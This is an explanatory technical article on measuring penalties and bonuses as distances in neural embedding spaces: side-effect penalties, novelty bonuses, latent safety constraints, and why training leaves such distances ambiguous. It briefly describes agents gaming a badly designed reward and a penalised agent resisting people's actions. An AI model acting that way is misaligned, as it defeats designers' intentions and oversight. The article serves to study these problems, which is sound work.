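# Penalties and bonuses measured as distances in learned representations

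## What does it mean to penalise or reward distance in a learned space?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, which is an ordered list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers use the distance between two such vectors in training. They subtract it from a robot's reward so that the robot leaves its surroundings alone. They add it to the reward of a program learning a video game so that the program looks for places it has not seen. They also cap it during the further training of a language model to keep the new version close to the old one. Whether the penalty, bonus or cap works as intended depends on which differences between inputs the network turns into large distances and which into small ones, and designers seldom choose that directly.

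Many of these terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to raise the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The environment determines the states, the possible actions and their consequences, but a person has to design the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference, and that an agent with a badly designed reward may score well by doing something unintended.

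### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and a list of everything it must leave alone has no obvious end. Side effects are changes like these, which the task did not call for and the designer did not want.

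A tempting shortcut is to penalise change as such. People have mostly arranged rooms to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse stand-in for the list that the designer cannot write. They put most proposals into one form:

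R(s) = R_task(s) − λ·d(s, b)

Here s is the current state, R_task is the reward the designer wrote for the task, b is the baseline (for instance, the room as the robot found it), d measures how far s is from b, and the weight λ scales the penalty for that distance.

The difficulty now is choosing the distance d. Suppose the state is a list of raw variables: the position of each object in millimetres, the angle of a fan's blades, and a 0 or 1 for whether the vase is whole. Sliding a chair by 30 centimetres changes the list by 300, while breaking the vase changes it by 1. The spinning fan changes the list constantly, though nobody would mind. Amodei and colleagues used the example of a spinning fan to show that whether a scene counts as constant or constantly changing can depend on the representation and the metric. Adding detail doesn't help. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work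 by Armstrong and Levinstein, observe that many environments are chaotic, so in a fine enough description almost any action leads to a very different state. The penalty then applies to almost every action, and the robot does best by standing still.

### From pixels to embeddings

A robot with a camera does not have even that list of variables. It has images, and a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers. Treating each image as a long vector and measuring the distance between two of them is close to useless. Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, compared three pictures of a green dot in a U-shaped maze. The dot had moved 0.5 units through the maze in one case and 2.0 in the other, but the pixel distances were 4.102 and 4.178. They were so close because once a small object has moved by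 more than its own width, roughly the same number of pixels change however far it goes.

*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) reports a related failure. As an agent moved towards a spot shown in a goal picture, the pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until the agent was nearly there. It never fell to zero, even on arrival, because two camera images never match exactly. Pixel distance can also be a poor measure of how much a change matters, since switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel in a room and a crack in the vase changes only a handful.

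So designers use an encoder φ, a network that maps an observation, a state or a text to a much shorter vector. This vector is called the embedding, or latent, and the set of possible vectors is the embedding space, or latent space. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the hope that the encoder keeps what matters for the task and drops the rest. For a self-driving car, it would keep the positions of other vehicles and drop the colour of the buildings. The penalty then becomes λ·d(φ(s), φ(b)), where d is the distance between the two embeddings.

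Two common ways to train an encoder are reconstruction and prediction. In reconstruction, a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the embedding, and training adjusts both networks until the copy is good. Prediction yields a world model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), this model consists of an encoder, which turns the observation into a latent, and a predictor, which estimates the next latent from the current one and a candidate action. Applying the predictor repeatedly gives an imagined future, so a planner can compare several courses of action before the robot moves.

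Training an encoder to reconstruct or predict does not require the distances between its embeddings to mean anything, because the training loss measures the quality of the reconstruction or prediction. Sommer and Schilling proved that two world models can predict equally well and still differ in which of two goals is nearer. When Zhao and colleagues trained an encoder on the maze pictures with reconstruction alone, the distance was 0.180 for the short move and 0.0153 for the long one, so the short move appeared nearly twelve times as long as the long one. When they trained an encoder on both reconstruction and the maze's dynamics, the distances were 1.092 and 2.255. That order is correct, but the ratio is about one to two, while the true ratio is one to four. These results show that the choice of training can reverse the ranking, but one maze and three pictures give little evidence of how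 often that happens.

### Three uses of the same term

In a safety penalty the designer subtracts λ·d(φ(s), φ(b)) from the reward, and the agent does best by keeping the distance small. Why a weighted penalty and not a flat prohibition? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, answer with a pair of cases. An agent hurrying from one place to another can save a moment by walking through a vase, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible. A rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette whatever it was worth, whereas a penalty of the right size outweighs the moment saved and does not outweigh the meal. (Their own measure of deviation, relative reachability, counts how many other states the agent can no longer reach so easily, and needs no encoder in its basic form.)

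A novelty bonus has the opposite sign, so the agent receives more reward the further it gets from what it has already seen, or the worse a network predicts what it finds. Yu and colleagues give the usual formula for combining such an intrinsic reward with the task reward, r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Exploration systems rely on these bonuses when the task reward is too rare to learn from.

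The remaining use of distance is as a constraint, a boundary in the latent space that the system must stay inside or outside. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a robot arm that sweeps clutter from a table. The user supplies a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects pushed into a certain corner, and the encoder turns it into a vector z_c. Every latent z with −sim(z, z_c) ≤ δ counts as a failure, where sim is cosine similarity, computed after a further trained mapping, and δ is a threshold. With δ = −0.9, for example, the forbidden region contains every latent whose similarity to z_c is at least 0.9. A safety filter uses the world model to predict whether the robot's action would lead into this region, and overrides the action if it would.

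In fine-tuning, the aim is more often to stay inside a region. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been through general training and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or polite replies. The extra training can damage what the model already did well, including refusing dangerous requests. A designer may therefore penalise the distance between the new model's internal vectors and those of the original on the same text. The baseline is then the original model rather than a state of a room, and the encoder itself changes during training.

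Yu and colleagues define the reward for approaching a goal g as −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where ψ encodes goals into φ's latent space. This has the same form as the safety penalty, with the goal in place of the baseline, so evidence about one is often relevant to the other.

### Four choices

Anyone who designs a penalty or bonus of this kind chooses an encoder, a baseline, a metric, and a weight or threshold, whether or not they think about each choice.

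The choice of baseline, the state from which distance is measured, affects what the penalty discourages. If the baseline is the room's starting state, the penalty also covers changes the robot did not cause, and Amodei and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist other people's actions and even the natural course of events. A common alternative is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. This works for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing in a car already moving on a motorway probably leads to a crash, so the penalty would measure distance from the state after the crash.

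The weight λ reflects how much the designer cares about side effects. It also converts units, since a distance between embeddings has no natural exchange rate with the reward for delivering a box. Doubling every coordinate in the latent space doubles the straight-line distance, although nothing in the room has changed, so the designer would have to halve λ to compensate. If λ is too small, the penalty fails to prevent side effects, and if it is too large, the robot neglects its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range in between can be narrow. If a designer starts with a high λ and gradually lowers it until the robot does some work, the robot may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

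A penalty with a given weight λ has the same solution as some constrained problem, roughly "do the task as well as possible without exceeding this amount of change". λ is then how much each unit of change beyond the limit counts against the solution (in optimisation theory, a Lagrange multiplier). A threshold can be easier to set from data. Agrawal and colleagues take pairs of observations labelled as showing the same kind of failure and choose the threshold δ so that a required share of the pairs, say 95 per cent, are no more than δ apart.

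### Ways to measure the distance

Suppose a two-dimensional latent space has its baseline at b = (3, 4) and two later embeddings at p = (6, 8) and q = (4, 3). Which embedding has moved more from the baseline?

| Metric | How to compute it | b to p | b to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Add up the absolute differences between coordinates | 7 | 2 |
| L2 (Euclidean) | Square the differences, add them, take the square root | 5 | 1.41 |
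| Cosine distance | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis | L2 after rescaling by the data's own spread (example below) | 1.73 | 2.83 |

By L2 distance, p has moved more than three times as far from b as q has. By cosine distance, p has not moved at all, because it lies in the same direction from the origin as b and differs only in being twice as long. The cosine of the angle between b and q is (3·4 + 4·3)/(5·5) = 0.96, so the cosine distance between them is 0.04. Ignoring a vector's length is useful if length tracks the brightness of the room, but if it tracks the number of broken objects, a penalty on cosine distance will not register the change in length when the robot breaks something.

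Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the data vary. It is the square root of (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The figures in the table are for embeddings assumed to have a standard deviation of 5 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and 0.5 across it. A move straight across the diagonal, like the one to q, is therefore rarer than a move mostly along it, like the one to p, so q is further away by this measure.

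Rescaling does not always help. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for approaching a goal image in latent space. They considered a Mahalanobis distance that weighted each dimension by the encoder's estimate of its precision, but plain Euclidean distance performed better in practice. A metric used during training can also shape the encoder. According to Echchahed and Castro, L1 tends to drive small differences to zero and so picks out a few distinct features, while L2 spreads the error over all features.

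Temporal distance is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, so it is a property of the environment rather than a formula applied to two vectors. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, point out that the expected number depends on the agent's policy, since an agent with a poor policy takes longer than one with the best policy. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, remove this dependence by using the smallest number of actions that could get from one state to the other. A designer who wants distances in the latent space to reflect step counts has to train for it. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) compares two rewards computed on the latents of one world model: cosine similarity to the goal, and the output of a separate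 network trained to predict the number of steps between two embeddings.

The number of steps between two states can also depend on the direction. One careless movement can break a vase, but no number of movements will restore it. L1, L2, cosine and Mahalanobis distance are the same in both directions, so they can't represent this difference. Steccanella and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this reason, since they used Euclidean distance to approximate the number of actions. They propose using a quasimetric instead, which satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) but doesn't have to be symmetric. The simplest version counts only the coordinates in which the first vector exceeds the second, so the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 0) is positive, but the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is zero.

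## Does training determine the distances between embeddings?

Once a designer has chosen a metric, the size of the penalty depends on where training has placed the embeddings, which many training objectives don't fully determine. Distances between embeddings are often what statisticians call non-identifiable, meaning that the data used to fit the model are compatible with more than one value for them.

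### Two world models with the same predictions

The result of Sommer and Schilling mentioned earlier, that equally good world models can disagree about which goal is nearer, rests on two assumptions. One is that the model is exact, so that encoding a state and applying the predictor gives the same latent as acting in the environment and encoding the result. With h for the predictor and T for the environment's deterministic dynamics,

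h(φ(s), a) = φ(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a.

If, in addition to the earlier assumptions, the displacements from φ(s) to two goals, φ(g₁) and φ(g₂), do not lie along one line, then some equally exact pair of models reverses the order of the two Euclidean distances. The ratio between the distances can also be arbitrarily large.

The proof takes any invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix can undo) and replaces the encoder φ with Aφ. The new predictor undoes A, makes the old prediction and applies A again: h_A(z, a) = A·h(A⁻¹z, a). Given the new embedding Aφ(s), it returns A·h(φ(s), a) = Aφ(T(s, a)), the new embedding of the next state. So the new model is exact over one step, and therefore over any number of steps. Because the two displacements point along different lines, A can be chosen to map them to unit vectors along the first and second axes and then stretch one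 axis by a factor R. This puts the goal in that direction R times as far away as the other.

Suppose s has the embedding (0, 0), g₁ has (1, 0) and g₂ has (0, 2), and that the action "right" adds (0.5, 0) to the latent while "up" adds (0, 0.5). The goals are at distances 1 and 2 from s. If we multiply the first coordinate of every embedding by 4 and let "right" add (2, 0), two moves to the right still lead from s to g₁, and four moves up still lead to g₂. If the model has a decoder, it can divide the first coordinate by 4 before it produces the image. Every prediction stays the same, but g₁ is now at distance 4 from s, while g₂ is still at distance 2.

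For a side-effect penalty, let s be the baseline, g₁ the room with a chair moved and g₂ the room with the vase broken. The penalty is λ for the chair and 2λ for the vase in the original model, but 4λ for the chair and 2λ for the vase in the stretched model. Changing λ cannot restore the original order, because λ multiplies both penalties.

The condition about the two displacements matters only because A is linear. If both goals lie in the same direction from s, a matrix scales both distances by the same factor, so the closer goal stays closer. But the same substitution works with any invertible function, and a nonlinear one can reverse the order even in this case.

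Assuming that predictions are exact is a stronger idealisation. An error of zero is zero in any coordinates, but a real model makes some errors. Many world models measure these errors as distances between the predicted latent and the actual one, so halving every coordinate cuts the squared error to a quarter. Training could therefore lower the loss by shrinking all the embeddings towards a single point, and designers add a term to keep them spread out. This term affects the distances but is unrelated to what a designer would count as damage.

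Sommer and Schilling conclude that accurate prediction does not determine whether latent distance agrees with the number of steps to a goal, so that agreement has to be "learned or imposed separately". They do not conclude that latent distance is a bad guide. In their planning tests, it did well in one environment and poorly in another.

### Cosine similarity in a recommender system

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a similar freedom in matrix factorisation, which is used to recommend films or products and is simple enough to solve with formulas. The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model has two matrices, A and B, each with a row of k numbers for every item. A row of B is an item's embedding, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that user has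 consumed. The dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding is the model's score for that pair, and training adjusts A and B to bring the scores, XABᵀ, close to X.

One common training objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + μ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The second term is a regulariser, which discourages large values, and μ sets its strength. A and B appear here only through the product ABᵀ. Take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The product is then AD·D⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ, so the loss and all the recommendations stay the same. The item embeddings do change, because each coordinate has been divided by an entry of D.

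Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and their scores for a user at (3, 1) are 4 and 2. If we double the items' first coordinate and halve the user's, the items move to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the user to (1.5, 1). The scores are still 4 and 2, but the items' cosine similarity is now 0.6. If we instead triple the items' second coordinate and divide the user's by three, the scores are again 4 and 2, but the similarity is −0.8. The same recommender can therefore represent the two items as unrelated, similar or nearly opposite.

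The most extreme case is when k equals the number of items. The best product then has the form ABᵀ = VSVᵀ, where the rows of V have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and S is a diagonal matrix. One permitted choice of D moves all of S into A and leaves B = V, so every item has a similarity of 0 to every other item, which Steck and colleagues call "bizarre". Moving S into B instead gives quite different item similarities, and the similarity between two users then equals the similarity between their raw records, without any smoothing from the model.

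They also tried a more ordinary case, with 50-dimensional embeddings for 20,000 simulated users and 1,000 simulated items in five clusters. Three reasonable choices of D gave very different patterns of similarity. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity, so real items would have had no correct answer to compare against.

A second common objective regularises the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately:

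‖X − XABᵀ‖² + μ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

With this regulariser, the columns can no longer be stretched freely. An entry d of D multiplies one column of the user embeddings by d and divides the matching column of the item embeddings by d. If the columns have lengths p and q, they contribute d²p² + q²/d² to the regulariser. This sum is smallest when the stretched columns are equally long. For example, if p = 1 and q = 4, the sum is 17 at d = 1 and reaches its minimum of 8 at d = 2. Rotations of the whole space remain possible, but they change neither angles nor distances.

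The first objective is equivalent to training with parts of the input randomly removed. The second works much like weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of a network's weights. Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which the first predicted held-out data better, so a designer who chooses by accuracy may pick the first, even though its similarities are arbitrary.

### Normalising during training

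*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this algebra but attributes the problem to applying cosine similarity to embeddings trained for dot products. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, a stretch along one axis would generally break that requirement. The normalisation has to happen during training, because scaling (2, 1) and (2, −1) to length 1 afterwards leaves their cosine similarity at 0.6, which still reflects the arbitrary stretch. Contrastive losses, which pull matching pairs of inputs together and push other pairs apart, commonly normalise the embeddings inside the loss. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both metrics rank neighbours in the same order.

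Bouhsine's proof has a gap because it assumes that every stretch breaks the unit-length requirement for at least one item. If the four items (±1, ±1)/√2 have their first coordinate multiplied by √1.5 and their second by √0.5, all four still have length 1, but the similarity between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 rises from 0 to 0.5. This arrangement is special, and a stretch along the axes will rarely preserve every length when many items point in varied directions. However, a loss that depends only on ABᵀ also permits changes that mix the axes. Normalisation still removes the ambiguity if there are at least k(k + 1)/2 items in general position, where k is the number of dimensions. For 50 dimensions that is 1,275 items, more than the 1,000 in the simulation above.

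Bouhsine proposes that a metric gives meaningful comparisons exactly when training leaves open no change of coordinates that would alter it. This criterion seems too generous. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), which looks for distances that keep their value under every change of coordinates a model permits, includes a simple counterexample, a distance that is 0 if two latents are identical and 1 if they differ. No invertible change of coordinates can alter this distance, but it is nearly useless. As a penalty, it would be the same for moving a cup by a centimetre as for burning down a kitchen. Steck and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether the unique solution of their second objective gives the best similarities.

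Some contrastive encoders learn to match two crops of the same photograph. One crop may include a broken vase that the other leaves out, but training still pulls their embeddings together. Even if training determines the distances uniquely, they may be small where a side-effect penalty needs them to be large. Uniqueness gives some assurance that a second training run with the same loss would produce the same penalty, but a designer needs separate evidence that the penalty is large for the right changes.

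### The last layer of a language model

A language model turns the text so far, x, into an embedding φ(x). It also has a vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) = exp(φ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(φ(x)ᵀγ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all words y′. This formula is the softmax. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that it does not determine a geometry. Replace γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector, and replace φ(x) with A⁻ᵀφ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A transposed. The dot product becomes φ(x)ᵀγ(y) + φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β. The extra term is the same for every word, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The training loss depends on the embeddings only through these probabilities, and so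 it is the same for every A.

The freedom in this layer goes no further than that. According to a theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), if two such models give identical probabilities for all texts and words, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. (*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) takes up the harder case of models whose outputs are only approximately equal.) The geometry here is therefore better determined than in an exact world model, where any invertible function will do. But linear maps can still change every distance and angle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the changes they survive:

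| Change of coordinates | What keeps its value |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with a shift | Rank of the centred data; which subspaces contain which |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | Also the angles between directions, and the order of nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and a shift | Also lengths and distances |

Whether training determines a distance also depends on where in the network a designer measures it. Each attention layer compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot products to decide how much one word should draw on another. In the standard design, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the output. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine similarity between two keys is not a property of the function the network computes. The same change does not affect the residual stream, the running vector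 to which each layer adds its result, so a distance penalty there avoids this problem.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the coordinates by a principle from outside training. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They suggest that the directions for two such concepts should be perpendicular in a sensible geometry, and they call an inner product (a generalised dot product, which defines lengths and angles) causal if it makes every such pair perpendicular.

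Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about a separable one. Learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man. From this they derive a family of candidates, of which the simplest is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

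where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. The corresponding distance is a Mahalanobis distance, and the rescaling behind it, called whitening, is also a common repair for uneven variance. It survives the change of coordinates above, because multiplying the unembeddings by A turns the covariance into A·Cov(γ)·Aᵀ and the A's cancel.

The matching formula for text embeddings gives the squared distance between two texts as δᵀ Cov(γ) δ, where δ = φ(x) − φ(x′). This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between each word's scores under the two texts. (Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use an equivalent formula to normalise their vectors.) The distance therefore reflects the model's predictions. It is zero when every score shifts by the same amount,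 which leaves the predictions identical, and it grows as the scores diverge. But it gives a word with almost no chance of appearing the same weight as a likely one, and it concerns only the next word.

The principle does not determine a single inner product either. In d dimensions an inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d directions perpendicular to one another fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. That leaves d free numbers, or 4,096 for the version of LLaMA-2 that Park and colleagues studied. They chose the simplest form and say they have no principle for preferring it.

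In tests on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary Euclidean inner product also did fairly well, which surprised the researchers, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the Euclidean inner product failed to capture meaning, but the causal one still worked.

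Perpendicularity may be weak evidence of learned structure, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same whitening to cases where the result ought to be different. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness rather than opposite, as one would expect. Categories made of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" also came out nearly perpendicular, and the pattern appeared even with random, untrained unembeddings.

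Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce this effect, but examine the exceptions. Across 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models, they found that the remaining overlaps matched known relationships between the languages. This is better evidence that the whitened geometry carries some meaning, at least for languages. The method is hard to extend to the concepts a safety penalty would need, because it requires pairs of single words that differ in just one concept. Nguyen and Leng note that truthfulness has no such pairs.

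### What fixes the distances in practice

Training produces one network, with definite weights and distances between its embeddings, so one could object that the argument above concerns only networks that might have existed. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the distances describe a single training run until someone shows that they are stable across random seeds and repeated runs. A designer who freezes an encoder can measure its distances and test them against examples. But a weight λ or a threshold tuned on that encoder may be wrong for the next one, even if the next one reaches the same loss.

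The optimiser partly determines which of the equally good geometries training reaches. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights in small steps, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in Euclidean terms, although the loss does not require it. This may explain the result for LLaMA-2, but Gemma-2B is a reason not to rely on this tendency.

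Weight decay fixes the relative scale of the axes in matrix factorisation by balancing column lengths, without regard to similarity. Deep networks often combine it with other regularisers that differ from layer to layer, and Steck and colleagues expect the combined effect on cosine similarity to be even harder to work out. Normalisation fixes the lengths of the embeddings. A contrastive loss influences distances more directly, because the designer chooses which pairs should be close.

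Steck and colleagues also propose comparing the model's outputs, the rows of XABᵀ, instead of its embeddings, because D cannot affect the outputs. This suits a recommender, whose outputs are scores for films or products. But a world model that reconstructs images outputs pictures, and comparing those brings back the problems of pixel distance.

The most direct method is to train the distance on target values. Steccanella and colleagues do this with step counts, and Sommer and Schilling train a separate network to estimate the steps remaining to a goal. Stretching an axis does not change the step count, so the ambiguity is gone wherever the targets are accurate and the network fits them. For a state unlike any in the training data, such as a pan on fire when no pan has caught fire before, the distance still depends on how the network extrapolates.

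## What happens when a few directions dominate the space?

When a designer measures distances in a frozen encoder's space, a few coordinates may supply most of every distance. Parupudi (2026) found in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* that one of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, holds 41 per cent of the variance of the sentence embeddings. The Euclidean distance between two sentences therefore depends heavily on that coordinate. Researchers call a space anisotropic when most of its variance lies in a few directions.

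### Measuring anisotropy

The oldest measure is the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of randomly chosen inputs. It is near 0 if the embeddings point equally in all directions and near 1 if they all point roughly the same way.

Other measures use variances. The principal directions of a set of embeddings are perpendicular directions chosen so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the next as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If the variances along them are v₁, …, v_d, the participation ratio is

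(v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²).

This is roughly the number of directions the embeddings use. It equals d if all the variances are the same and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. A simpler measure is the share of the total variance in the coordinate with the most variance. Parupudi reports all of these for nineteen encoders, including the following four.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Participation ratio, as a share of all dimensions | Variance in the largest coordinate |
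|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 37.1% | 0.4% |

Mean cosine and variance share can disagree. E5-large has a higher mean cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, but its variance is spread far more evenly. The mean cosine also reflects any constant that all the embeddings share. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of every embedding, random pairs will have a cosine near 1, but Euclidean distances stay the same because the 100 cancels in subtraction. A coordinate that averages zero but varies enormously can dominate the Euclidean distance while leaving the mean cosine near 0. The variance share is therefore the better guide for a Euclidean penalty. A designer who penalises cosine distance should check both measures, because a shared constant shrinks every cosine distance.

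### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the mean cosine between randomly chosen words in three language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. The mean was above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last, where two random words had vectors pointing in almost the same direction. Researchers usually described such embeddings as occupying a narrow cone.

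In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the cone to a few coordinates. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In two late layers of the XLNet model, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99 per cent of the mean cosine. It also determined which words looked similar. When they removed the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the old ones. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions and reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

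Setting each coordinate to zero in turn shows how much the model's predictions depend on it. In XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The values in these coordinates often depended on whether a word came first in the text or was a full stop. A distance penalty in such a layer would respond strongly to position and punctuation, and only weakly to most of what the model uses to predict words.

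In larger models, a few directions dominate even more. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for values above 100 that were also about a thousand times the median of their layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive values sat in two fixed coordinates, at the first word of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their averages made no difference. So these values are necessary, but they act as constants and hold almost no information about the text.

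These coordinates are constant only relative to their size, however. The largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The expected squared difference in a coordinate between two unrelated texts is twice its variance, which is about 40,000 for this coordinate and 0.18 for a typical one with a standard deviation of 0.3. At those words, the largest coordinate therefore adds more to the squared distance than thousands of ordinary coordinates combined.

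The effect of these directions also depends on where in the network the designer measures distance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same pattern in newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. One or two early blocks add the huge values and a few late blocks cancel them, so a distance computed on the final output largely avoids them. They could also suppress the huge values without harming language modelling by changing how the network normalises its vectors. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by changing the optimiser. This dominance therefore seems to result from design and training choices that developers could change.

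### Which metrics cope with it

Parupudi tested whether a different metric helps without changing the encoder. The study covered nineteen encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, nineteen metrics that need no fitting, and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The labels show how similar two sentences are, whether they are paraphrases, or whether one follows from the other. Parupudi scored each metric by its Spearman rank correlation with these labels, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. Nine encoders had more than 1 per cent of their variance in one coordinate, and Parupudi calls these crowded. The other ten were well spread.

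| Metric | Mean gain over cosine, crowded encoders | Mean gain over cosine, well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| L1 | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| L2 (Euclidean) | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Chebyshev | −0.115 | −0.042 |

The rank-based metric replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so a value of 3,000 counts only as the largest. Canberra distance divides each difference by the sizes of the two values. Chebyshev distance keeps only the largest difference, which makes it the most sensitive to a rogue dimension, and it performed poorly.

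The best alternative for each encoder and dataset beat cosine by an average of 0.055 on crowded encoders, but only 0.001 on well-spread ones. Choosing the best alternatives after seeing the results overstates their advantage, but the rank-based metric alone achieved nearly the whole gain. The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the size of the gain, with a linear correlation of 0.95 across the nineteen encoders. Without GPT-2, an outlier, the correlation is 0.91.

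Model size does not explain the result, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and another encoder with 7 billion parameters gained 0.004. Scaling every embedding to length 1 changed almost nothing. Training is harder to rule out, because most of the well-spread encoders had been trained to compare texts and most of the crowded ones had not. Parupudi points to two exceptions, E5-Mistral and multilingual BERT, in which the gain followed the geometry rather than the training. But these two encoders are modest evidence, because their variance shares of 2.6 and 0.5 per cent are quite close to the dividing line.

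A removal test gives stronger support. Parupudi deleted the ten leading principal directions from every encoder and rescored the metrics. On the crowded encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage over it fell by 87 per cent. Deleting ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10 per cent. On the well-spread encoders, deleting the leading directions made cosine slightly worse, so those directions held useful information.

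Parupudi does not treat this as clean causal proof, because deleting those directions also removes anything else they encode. Cosine's score of 0.417 after the repair is still far below the 0.602 it reached on well-spread encoders, so crowding probably accounts for only part of the gap.

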